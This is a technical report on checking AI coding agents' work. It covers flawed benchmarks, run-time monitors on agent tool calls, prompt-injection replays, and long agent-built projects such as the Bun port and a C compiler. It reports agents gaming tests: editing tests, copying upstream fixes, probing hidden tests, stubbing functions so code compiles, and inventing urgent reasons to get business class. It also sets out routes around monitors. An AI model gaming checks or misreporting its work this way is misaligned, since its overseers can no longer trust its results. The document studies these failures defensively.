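Project maintainers apply a stricter standard than passing the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three projects without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human patches that the projects had accepted. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written, which tests of behaviour wouldn't detect. However, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest model in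 the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Longer tasks leave more room for an agent to pass the tests without meeting the goal. *SpecBench* (2026) has 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Agents can see tests that exercise each feature separately, while withheld tests combine the features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the withheld ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but it probably includes honest mistakes too, since features that work separately can fail together even when a careful engineer wrote them.

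### Tests that reject correct work

A check can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests require implementation details that the task description never mentions. Some descriptions omit a requirement that the tests enforce, or point towards the wrong behaviour. In other tasks, the tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

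The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro judged 34.1% of its tasks broken, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. The model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, so in at least another 5% the model passed despite a different fault, such as a requirement it was never told about. It might have guessed the requirement from the surrounding code or found the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

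A test that rejects correct work does more harm when an agent is trying to pass it. The agent may change correct code to satisfy the test, whereas a person who trusts their own code may report that the test is wrong. Suppose the check in the earlier example rejects 15 of the 60 correct results, and the agent reworks all 15 until they satisfy the mistaken tests. The company would still see 92 passes, but only 45 of them, or 49%, would be correct.

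### Making checks harder to exploit

**Withholding checks.** When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on their SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero, because an agent can't easily fit its code to tests it hasn't seen. But the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

A company can avoid this loss by giving the agent one set of tests and withholding another until the end. If the withheld tests let through 10% of the faulty results that passed the visible ones, about three of the 32 faulty passes would remain, and 95% of all remaining passes would be correct. This works only while the agent learns nothing about the withheld tests. If the company reports each failure and asks for another attempt, the agent will soon search for a way past those tests too.

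Withheld tests may also leak. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version of the benchmark that blocks internet access and removes each project's later history so that models can't look up the human fix.

OpenAI's second audit suggests another precaution, which is to tell the agent the requirements but not the tests. The company should tell the agent that every confirmed write must survive the loss of any one disk, but it can keep secret which data the tests store and when they make a disk fail.

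**Preventing edits.** Agents with read-only tests solved about as many ordinary tasks as agents with full access, and they could no longer pass by changing the tests. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, since the Claude models cheated mainly by changing tests. It doesn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises the tested inputs. Property-based tests make that harder because they can generate new inputs on every run, though an agent could still exploit inputs the generator never produces.

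An agent that writes its own properties can pass the check by weakening them instead of editing a test. Shukla and colleagues reduce this risk by having the agent write its first invariants before it opens the code, when it doesn't yet know which ones will fail.

**Pairing checks.** A company can also combine two checks so that the easiest way to pass one fails the other. For example, a service that keeps everything in memory would match the dictionary until a test restarted the machine and requested the same keys again. Cheng and colleagues use such a pair in Specula, where the model must allow every recorded run but exclude every forbidden state. They didn't measure how much the pairing contributes by itself. A pair fails if one shortcut satisfies both checks, so somebody has to look for one that does.

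**Changing the instructions.** Zhong and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions could affect cheating as much as access to the tests did. Their strictest instructions told agents to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. In a separate experiment, agents could also end the task by flagging it for a person. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with two contradictory tests.

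| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to flag the task | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to flag the task | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Giving the model an option to flag a task takes almost no effort. It greatly reduced cheating by both OpenAI models, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems, but it still cheated more than half the time on realistic ones, so success on small examples is poor evidence that the instructions will work on a four-day task.

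Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI's models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Other AI models can instead check for cheating by reading the record of the agent's work. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, these monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

### Checking the task before work starts

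If the tests contradict the description, the company would do better to find out before an agent starts work. Biyani and Dvijotham built SpecGuard to look for such contradictions in three steps:

1. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a small Lean program that behaves as the description requires.
2. A second agent translates what each test demands into Lean, without judging whether it is right.
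3. A third agent writes code that runs the Lean program on each test's input and compares the result with what the test demands.

For example, a task for Django, a web framework, says that years must have four digits, so year 1 should appear as "0001". An altered test expects "001". The Lean program produces "0001", and Lean's kernel confirms that any code that agrees with the program must fail the test. This proof is about the two translations, so it applies to the original task only if both are faithful.

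Biyani and Dvijotham compared SpecGuard with an AI judge on 349 SWE-bench tasks with altered tests. The judge inspected the project and decided by majority vote over five attempts. SpecGuard and the judge both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | SpecGuard | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Reached no conclusion | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on the original tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

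SpecGuard produced a proof for 51.1% of the altered tasks. With Claude Fable 5 it found more conflicts, 72.8%, but proved slightly fewer.

Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that SpecGuard wrongly cleared far fewer tasks than the judge. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, it did so by marking tasks inconclusive where the judge cleared them, not by finding more conflicts. The benefit depends on what the company does with inconclusive tasks. If the company lets them through, 43% of the conflicted tasks go ahead, slightly more than with the judge. If the company holds them for a person to read, it stops about 92% of the conflicted tasks but also delays about 24% of the sound ones.

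Most real tasks probably have no conflict, so false alarms matter more. If ten tasks in 100 have a conflict, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol would flag about six of them and about five of the other 90, so almost half its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable, since a check costs about $0.26 and a person can quickly read a short description and one test. Some alarms counted as false in the experiment may have been correct, because OpenAI found that many of the original SWE-bench tests were faulty.

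The proofs also need some checking. An expert examined 60 of them and judged 52 faithful. In one proof, for a task where the altered test wrongly required an error, the comparison always returned "fail" regardless of what the test required. The verdict was correct, but the proof was a vacuous pass because the result would have been the same for any test. Outside the benchmark, on 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects, SpecGuard found nine, missed one and reached no conclusion on twelve.

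SpecGuard handles only behaviour that maps an input to an output, so it can't yet check requirements about crashes or simultaneous writes, which matter most for the storage service. It also detects contradictions between the tests and the description, but not gaps in the tests. If the description says confirmed writes must survive a restart and the tests never restart the machine, SpecGuard would report no conflict, and the agent could pass with a service that writes nothing to disk.

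## Rules on an agent's actions during a long task

Tests and proofs of the finished code do not show what the agent did while writing it. An agent could wipe a customer database on the second day and still deliver a correct storage service on the fourth. In 2026, AI agents accessed outside systems without authorisation, so a rule stating which systems an agent may access is also useful.

A run-time monitor applies such rules while the agent works. A language model can change a database or send an email only by outputting a tool call, with arguments such as the query to run, for surrounding software to carry out. The monitor checks each call against the rules before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

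### One rule over five steps

Suppose the company doesn't want the agent to write to the production database, which holds real customers' data, before a backup has succeeded. In logic, the rule is:

For every step *t*: if *t* writes to production, there is an earlier step *s* at which a backup succeeded.

The monitor has to remember only whether a backup has succeeded so far. At the start, the answer is no.

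| Step | Call the agent proposes | Backup so far? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the list of accounts | No | Allow | The agent gets the list |
| 2 | Back up the database | No | Allow | The backup fails because the disk is full |
| 3 | Delete the test accounts | No | Block | Nothing changes |
| 4 | Back up the database to another disk | No | Allow | The backup succeeds |
| 5 | Delete the test accounts | Yes | Allow | The test accounts disappear |

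Steps 3 and 5 are the same call, so a monitor with no memory would have to treat them alike. The monitor also has to record how each backup ended. If it had changed its answer to "yes" when the agent requested a backup in step 2, it would have allowed the deletion in step 3.

Under this rule, one backup on Monday permits every write until Thursday. The company might therefore require a backup of the same database within the past hour. The monitor would then have to store the time of each database's latest successful backup.

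### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can achieve if it only watches a run and halts it before a forbidden step. He proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. This follows from how little the monitor knows:

- It observes one run, so it can't enforce a requirement that depends on comparing runs, such as the requirement that public outputs never depend on a secret.
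- It doesn't know what the agent will do next. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor can't wait for a later step to put things right, because the run might end first.
- It has to act at some point, so every unacceptable run must go wrong after a finite number of steps.

Such a monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. One example is "The agent will finish by Friday", because the deadline will still pass if the monitor halts the agent. Schneider makes this point about a limit on how many seconds a program may have to wait for a resource. If the limit counted the program's steps instead, a monitor could enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

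A rule of this kind can prevent a forbidden act but can't ensure that the agent finishes the job. Schneider gives the example of a rule that, once a customer has paid, the seller's program may do nothing except provide the service. The program can obey this rule by stopping as soon as it has the money. Similarly, an agent that gives up after step 3 has obeyed the backup rule.

Later researchers studied monitors that can also hold back a program's actions or insert actions of their own, and proved that these can enforce some properties that aren't safety properties. For example, an agent might be required to eventually delete every temporary copy it makes of customer data. A monitor that can only halt the agent may leave copies behind, but one that can insert actions could delete the remaining copies when the agent stops. This works because deleting a file is simple enough for the monitor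 to do itself, but it couldn't finish a more complex task, such as writing the rest of a storage service.

### Hazards stopped and work blocked

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for rules on agents. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the monitor prompts the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, substitute a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider.

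Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that controls a robot arm. They gave it ten categories of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out as many as 79% of the instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the result is little evidence of how well rules prevent hazards that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote the rules instead, they missed about 29% of the hazards.

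Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In 58 of the flagged attempts (17%), a person inspected the code, judged it harmless and let it run. Of the 89 attempts the rules didn't flag, 58 were in two categories where the agent's code didn't contain the requested fault. The rules flagged 91% of attempts in the other categories.

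All 750 instructions were risky, so this test can't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured this by replaying recorded runs from a collection called AgentDojo through a monitor. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in an email or another document. Five general rules each required approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money. The rules flagged 70% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29% of the runs with no attack.

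The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, because the user states a task once and says nothing afterward. The rules therefore flagged every risky action, including those a user would have approved. In τ-bench, another collection of recorded runs, users answer the agent's proposals, and in about half of the conversations they give permission before the agent makes a change. The same rules would probably raise fewer false alarms there.

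A more specific rule can also reduce false alarms. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues tried flagging a payment only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier records. False alarms fell from 44% of legitimate runs to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%. But if attackers hijacked ten runs in every 1,000, this rule would flag seven of them along with about 240 legitimate ones, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. The 24% is also uncertain because it is based on only 25 legitimate runs, six of which were flagged.

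### Helping a blocked agent to finish

An agent blocked by a rule still has to find another way to do its task. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) observed that an agent may keep proposing the same forbidden call if the monitor only blocks it. Their monitor, MENTOR, also suggests what the agent could do next.

To set up MENTOR, a strong language model translates a company's written procedures into rules about the order of tool calls and limits on their arguments. For each stage of a task, software then works out which calls would make it impossible to follow the procedures and which would bring the task closer to completion. Suppose the travel procedures require an agent to check the distance before it books anything. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago first, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance between those two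 cities. Checking a different route, such as Toronto to Montreal, wouldn't satisfy the rule.

MENTOR also blocks the agent from declaring the task finished before it has booked the trip. This rule is a safety property, which a monitor can enforce. It replaces a liveness property that a monitor cannot enforce, namely that the agent eventually books the trip. The agent can still reach its call limit without booking anything, and MENTOR then lets it stop.

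Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs passed. The table gives some of their results for the version that sends the agent its advice as text.

| Tasks | Agent's model | No monitor | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 77% |
| Company operations | Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 72% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% |
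| Retail | Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Banking | Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% |
| Healthcare | Qwen3.6 | 87% | 92% |

These figures combine following the rules with completing the task, so they don't show how many violations MENTOR prevented or how many legitimate calls it blocked. But a monitor that often blocked legitimate work would have lowered them. One explanation for why rules can raise success rates, from *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), is that blocking a mistaken change prevents it from corrupting data that the rest of the task depends on.

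The evidence that MENTOR's advice works better than blocking alone is weaker. Gemma 4 succeeded on 51% of the company operations tasks with no monitor, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. With only 47 tasks, each percentage has a standard error of about seven points, so the gap between the two monitors could be due to chance. Even with MENTOR, both models in the table failed most of the retail tasks.

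### Cedar rules at AWS

AWS sells an agent monitor that uses Cedar, the access-rule language whose model AWS engineers proved correct in several respects. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call that passes through it and blocks any call that no rule permits. The gateway also gives the agent a list of tools, which omits any tool that the rules would always block.

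According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a Cedar rule can refer to the caller's identity, the tool being called and the arguments. The identity comes from a login token that the language model can't alter, but the model chooses the arguments. A Cedar rule could forbid every write to production, or any refund above a certain amount, but it couldn't express the backup rule because it can't refer to earlier calls.

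Software can analyse Cedar rules before anyone uses them. It can detect a rule that permits everything, a rule that can never permit anything, and two rules that conflict. It can also show whether an edit makes the rules more permissive. But it can't check whether the rules match what the company meant. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the example rule permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would block a refund of exactly $500.

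In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a rule that permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour. The backup rule would have the same form, with a successful backup in place of the approval.

A Dogwood rule can look back at most 24 hours, and only within one session, so it can't check the full history of a four-day task. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, so it can start a new session with an empty history. This makes the backup rule stricter, because the agent has to make a new backup, but weakens a limit on the number of deletions, because the count returns to zero. Adding or changing a history-based rule also ends the current sessions.

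Whoever writes a rule must also decide whether it refers to requests or results. The backup rule must refer to results, because a failed backup is useless. A spending limit must count requests, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) illustrates. Suppose an agent may transfer $5,000 in total and makes three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

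Cedar's automatic analysis also doesn't work on rules that refer to history, according to InfoQ, and AWS plans to support liveness properties but doesn't yet. AWS's documentation explains how these rules work but includes no measurements of how many violations they prevent or how much legitimate work they block.

### Ways around a correct rule

A monitor can block only the calls that pass through it. If the company's agent also has an ordinary shell and the database password, it can delete the test accounts without using the monitored tool. Schneider noted the same problem with a rule against sending messages after reading a file, since a program may have many ways to send a message and the rule has to cover all of them. Closing the other routes is usually easier than listing them. If only the gateway has the database password, the agent can't write to production any other way.

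Permitted steps can also add up to a harmful result. If the agent is allowed to read customer records, create files and publish files on the company's website, it could publish a file of customers' addresses without making a forbidden call. A rule against publishing anything after reading customer records would prevent this but, like the rule against sending messages after reading a file, would also block harmless work. The company needs a rule based on where a file's contents came from, which requires the monitor to track data from one file to the next.

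Kekatos and colleagues also replayed 483 recorded attacks in which each call looks harmless on its own. Their general rules fired before the final, harmful step in only 57. In another 297, the rules first fired at the final step, which is still early enough if the monitor can block that call. The rules never fired in the remaining 129.

Enforcing a rule also depends on recognising the things it mentions. To enforce "never send customer data outside the company", a monitor must recognise customer data. If it only looks for database columns called "email" or "phone", it will miss a phone number that a customer typed into a comment. Even types of action are hard to recognise. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords in their names, and the results exactly matched a person's labels for 47 of 54 tools. At first, the keyword "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched the names of tools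 for the messaging service Slack.

A language model can recognise such terms more flexibly, and MENTOR uses one to interpret the user's request and any tool results written in ordinary language. But that model can make mistakes too, and even a correct rule will then be applied to incorrect facts.

The monitor should also not rely on the agent for those facts. In one set of travel tasks, the procedures allowed business class only for urgent trips, and Anand and colleagues found that agents often invented an urgent reason. MENTOR instead looks for the reason in the user's original request. Kekatos and colleagues advise that a monitor trust a record only if it came from a lookup the agent actually made, because attackers may plant false entries in what the agent reads.

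For the backup rule, the monitor should get the result from the backup system, not from the agent's report. Even a genuine success message may not be enough, because after the monitor blocks the deletion in step 3, the quickest way for the agent to satisfy the rule might be to back up a single empty table. The company could prevent this by counting a backup as successful only after restoring it to a spare machine and comparing the number of records with production.

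## Long software projects done by agents under partial checks

Two accounts from 2026 describe agents that worked for a week or more and wrote far more code than anyone could carefully read in that time. Both come from Anthropic employees who used Anthropic's models. In each project, the agents kept working until their code passed a large collection of tests. Unlike most projects, both also had an existing program that did the same job and could be used to find the right answer.

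### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Developers download it over 22 million times a month, and Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, uses it in its coding tool Claude Code. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes. Agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating them by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

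Bun's existing tests were the main oracle for the agents' translation from Zig to Rust. They are written in TypeScript, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, the suite makes about 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. Agents could also compare each translated file with the Zig original. The Rust compiler checked for memory errors except in "unsafe" blocks, which in July held about 27,000 of the new version's 780,000 lines.

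Sumner spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and tried the method on three files. He then had up to 64 agents work on all 1,448 files. Nothing compiled at first, and the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. By 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running.

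When Sumner gave the agents the intermediate goal of getting the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The test suite would probably have exposed most of the empty functions later, but not those that no test depended on.

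Two agents reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a connection, and Rust then immediately freed the connection's memory. The library would have used that memory a moment later and then freed it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library will do.

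The agents also interfered with each other's work. Minutes into the main run, one used a command that sets aside unfinished changes, another brought them back, and a third discarded everything. Sumner banned those commands in the agents' instructions. Instructions weren't enough for some of the heavier tests, so he had the operating system limit the agents' memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

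By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. He describes four.

| Fault | Cause | What a test would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some React projects failed to update while a developer was editing them | Rust removes certain assertions from the version that users run, including a function call inside one of them | The version that users run |
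| Reading some text crashed Bun | The old code ignored a stray last byte, and its Rust replacement didn't | Text in the UTF-16 format with an odd number of bytes |
| Some large projects crashed Bun | A temporary value cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272 | More than 270,272 such filenames |
| The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | The new code looked for colour markers in the finished text as well as in the template | A name displayed as a link just before a colour marker |

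More than a million checks passed despite these faults. The large-project crash also involved a bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, where the higher limit had kept it from being triggered. Checking a port against its original can miss mistakes like this because both versions share them.

The team has since run its parsers on 100 billion generated inputs, which led to about 15 fixes. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that remain in the last Zig version. In one test, 2,000 builds in a single process used 6,745 MB of memory with the old version and 609 MB with the new one. This evidence suggests that the port improved Bun, but nearly all of it comes from Sumner, who works for the company that sells the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a reference to the new version in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic had shipped it. The count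 of 19 faults is a minimum, since most users hadn't yet switched to the new version.

The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. seL4 cost $362 per line, but that paid for a proof. The port's figure also leaves out Sumner's time and the work Bun's developers had already done writing tests. Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and read much of the code alongside the original. Few companies with 40,000 unread lines of agent-written code would have someone who knows the system as well as he knows Bun.

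### A C compiler with less supervision

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, left his agents alone much more. He asked 16 of them, running Claude Opus 4.6, to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, for just under $20,000. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the surrounding tools, because agents with a faulty check would solve the wrong problem.

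The agents tested their compiler on existing collections of C test programs and on open-source software such as the database SQLite. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of these collections, including a demanding one from GCC's developers, and it compiled a version of Linux that starts on three kinds of processor.

The kernel was a difficult test to learn from, because it either works as a whole or doesn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again by using GCC as an oracle:

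1. GCC compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handles the rest.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault isn't in the new compiler's share.
3. If it fails, GCC takes over some of that share, and the test runs again.

Repeating this let each agent trace a failure to a few files and work on a different bug from the others. The method needs a trusted program that can stand in for any part of the new one, and a company that asks for an entirely new service has no such program.

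Carlini also lists the agents' failures. Even with every optimisation on, their compiler produced slower programs than GCC did with every optimisation off, which a test that only compares outputs can't detect. On one kind of processor, Linux starts with a short stage of 16-bit code that must fit in 32 KB, and the agents' version took over 60 KB. The compiler therefore passes that stage to GCC, which Carlini describes as cheating, although the kernel starts correctly. The compiler also lacked a reliable assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, and couldn't compile every project.

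Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop changes from breaking existing code, but he couldn't remove several of the limitations. He warns that with autonomous agents "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

An outside expert has reviewed some of these claims, unlike most of the claims about Bun. Willison quotes Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, as calling the result "a competent textbook implementation". This is good for two weeks' work, but many textbooks explain how to write a C compiler. The agents had no internet access, though Opus had presumably learned from many compilers in training.

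### Applications with nothing to compare against

Opus 4.6 did much worse when it had only a description of what users wanted. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) had nine models build or extend web applications from written requirements that did not specify how the code should work. An automatic evaluator then used each application through a browser, as a customer would. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but only 46% of its applications were fully correct at the first attempt. GPT-5.2 reached 42%, and no open-weight model exceeded 12%. Similarly, *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues) tested models on 100 written specifications for web applications, and the best model completed 58% of the tasks.

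The comparison with the compiler isn't controlled. Carlini's agents had two weeks, $20,000 and thousands of chances to correct themselves, and web applications are a different kind of software. Newer models also do better. Vaezipoor reports in *Vibe Check* that by May 2026 Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of ViBench's tasks for building applications from scratch and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%. The set of applications had changed, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly. Vaezipoor's employer has also invested in Replit, the coding company that helped create the benchmark.

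The kinds of failure may be more useful to a company than the scores. Shukla and colleagues report that, in ViBench's failure analysis, a substantial share of the failures came from requirements the agent had omitted or misunderstood, though they give no percentage. Tests can miss both problems, since an omitted feature has no code to crash and usually no test to fail. When a requirement is misunderstood, the code and tests can agree with each other and still be wrong, which is why Spec-Driven PBT starts from the requirements.

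Columbia University's DAPLab tested five coding tools and found much the same problem. Its *9 Critical Failure Patterns of Coding Agents* (2026) draws on hundreds of failures in more than 15 applications, and its *Why Vibe Coding Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) identifies error handling and business logic as the most serious and common problems. These failures were often silent, so the application seemed to run properly without doing what the user had asked.

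In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), where agents build whole projects interactively, giving them more information about the requirements closed only part of the performance gap. Letting agents run and debug their code immediately explained the improvement more directly. Bun's agents had both kinds of help, because the same tests specified what Bun should do and checked whether their version did it.

### An invented case: three days on a billing service

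Neither Sumner nor Carlini mentions using a formal model of the design, so their projects can't show how one would compare with other checks. An invented example can at least show which faults each check could detect.

Suppose the company's billing service calculates what each customer owes and asks a payment provider to charge their card. The service keeps its records in one old database, and the company asks an agent to replace that database with new storage on three machines. On the first day, the agent designs the new storage and writes the code. On the second, it copies two million records while the service keeps running. On the third, it switches the service to the new storage and deletes the old records.

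The company uses four checks:

- **Design model.** TLC searches a small model of the new storage, the billing service and the payment provider. Machines can crash and messages can get lost. The invariants are that no confirmed record disappears and that nobody pays the same bill twice.
- **Property tests.** A generator produces bills, refunds, crashes and lost messages. The tests compare the new service's replies with the old one's, and count the charges that reach a simulated payment provider.
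- **Selected proofs.** Kani proves that saving a record and reading it back returns the original, for every possible record.
- **Action rules.** A monitor stops the agent from deleting an old record unless the record has a mark showing that it has been copied. The agent can connect only to systems on a list, and all its connections go through the monitor.

In the table, "excluded" means the fault can't occur as long as the check's assumptions hold. "Invisible" means the check passes with or without the fault.

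| Fault | Design model | Property tests | Selected proofs | Action rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crash loses a confirmed bill | Excluded from the design, but not from the code | Likely caught, because the tests cause crashes | Invisible: the proof involves no crashes | Invisible: the finished service loses it, not the agent |
| A customer pays twice after a retry | Excluded from the design, but not from the code | Likely caught, because the tests lose messages and count charges | Invisible: the proof doesn't cover payments | Invisible: the finished service makes the charge |
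| A bill above $21,474,836.47 changes when saved | Invisible: the model has no amounts | Likely caught, if the generator favours extreme amounts | Excluded | Invisible: writing this code breaks no rule |
| The tax rule is wrong in both services | Invisible: the model has no taxes | Invisible: both services give the same answer | Invisible: the record is saved correctly | Invisible: copying the rule is allowed |
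| The new service can't export invoices | Invisible: the model has no exports | Invisible: the generator never requests one | Invisible: there is no code to prove anything about | Invisible: leaving out a feature requires no action |
| Listing a large customer's invoices takes 40 seconds | Invisible: the model has no clock | Invisible: test customers have few invoices | Invisible: the proof doesn't cover speed | Invisible: slow code breaks no rule |
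| The finished service writes the provider's secret key to its log | Invisible: the model has no key | Invisible: the tests don't read the log | Invisible: the proof doesn't cover logging | Invisible: the rules cover only the agent |
| The agent sends the secret key to an outside website | Invisible: the model leaves out the agent | Invisible: the finished code is unaffected | Invisible: same reason | Excluded, if the website isn't on the list |
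| The agent deletes a bill it hasn't copied | Invisible: the model leaves out the move | Invisible: the tests use their own data | Invisible: the proof doesn't cover the move | Excluded |
| Nobody can understand the code | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |

The limit of $21,474,836.47 comes from storing the amount in cents as a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647.

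The first two faults need separate checks. Random crashes would probably reveal code that departs from the design by confirming a bill too early. They are less likely to reveal a design fault as rare as DynamoDB's, which the model helps find.

Half of the faults in the table get past all four checks. That proportion depends on which faults were included, so it can't be used to estimate how many real faults would get through. Comparing the two services can't reveal a mistake they share, just as a comparison with Bun's old code couldn't have exposed the bug that the agents copied from it. The checks also miss a missing feature, because the generator only produces the requests somebody thought to include.

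The company could make four of these five faults much easier to catch at little cost:

- An accountant could work out a few bills by hand, including the tax.
- A script could list every operation that customers used in the old service last year and try each one in the new service.
- The tests could include a customer with 100,000 invoices and allow two seconds for the list.
- The tests could use a fake key with an unusual value and then search every log for it.

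Catching unreadable code would still require a reader. The other four additions are easy to think of once the faults are listed in a table. But a company that starts from the requirements would first have to realise that invoices need exporting, and ViBench's results suggest that agents can't yet be relied on to notice this.

### Combining guarantees across stages

A long task can fail even if every stage passes its own check. Suppose one stage guarantees *B* if *A* is true when it starts, and the next guarantees *D* if *C* is true when it starts. Together they guarantee *D* from *A* only if *B* implies *C*. Checking each stage separately doesn't establish that *B* implies *C*.

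In the billing case, the agent loses a refund even though the copying and deletion steps seem compatible. On the second day, the agent copies a customer's bill for $110, confirms that the new storage has it, and marks the old record. An hour later, the customer gets a $30 refund, which is recorded only in the old database because the service is still using it. On the third day, the agent switches to the new storage and deletes the old record, including the refund. The monitor allows the deletion because the record is marked.

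The copying stage guaranteed that the new storage held every marked record as it stood when the agent copied it, but the deletion stage needed the new storage to hold the current version. The two conditions look the same if they don't specify which version of the record they mean. The earlier proof that copying and deleting can't lose a record also assumed that nothing else changes the data, but a running billing service changes it constantly.

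The company can close this gap in several ways. The service could stop accepting changes while the agent copies the records, so the copies stay current. It could save every change in both places. Or it could remove a record's mark whenever the record changes, so the agent has to copy it again before deleting it. With this last method, the service also has to stop accepting changes briefly at the end, or a refund could arrive between the final copy and the switch.

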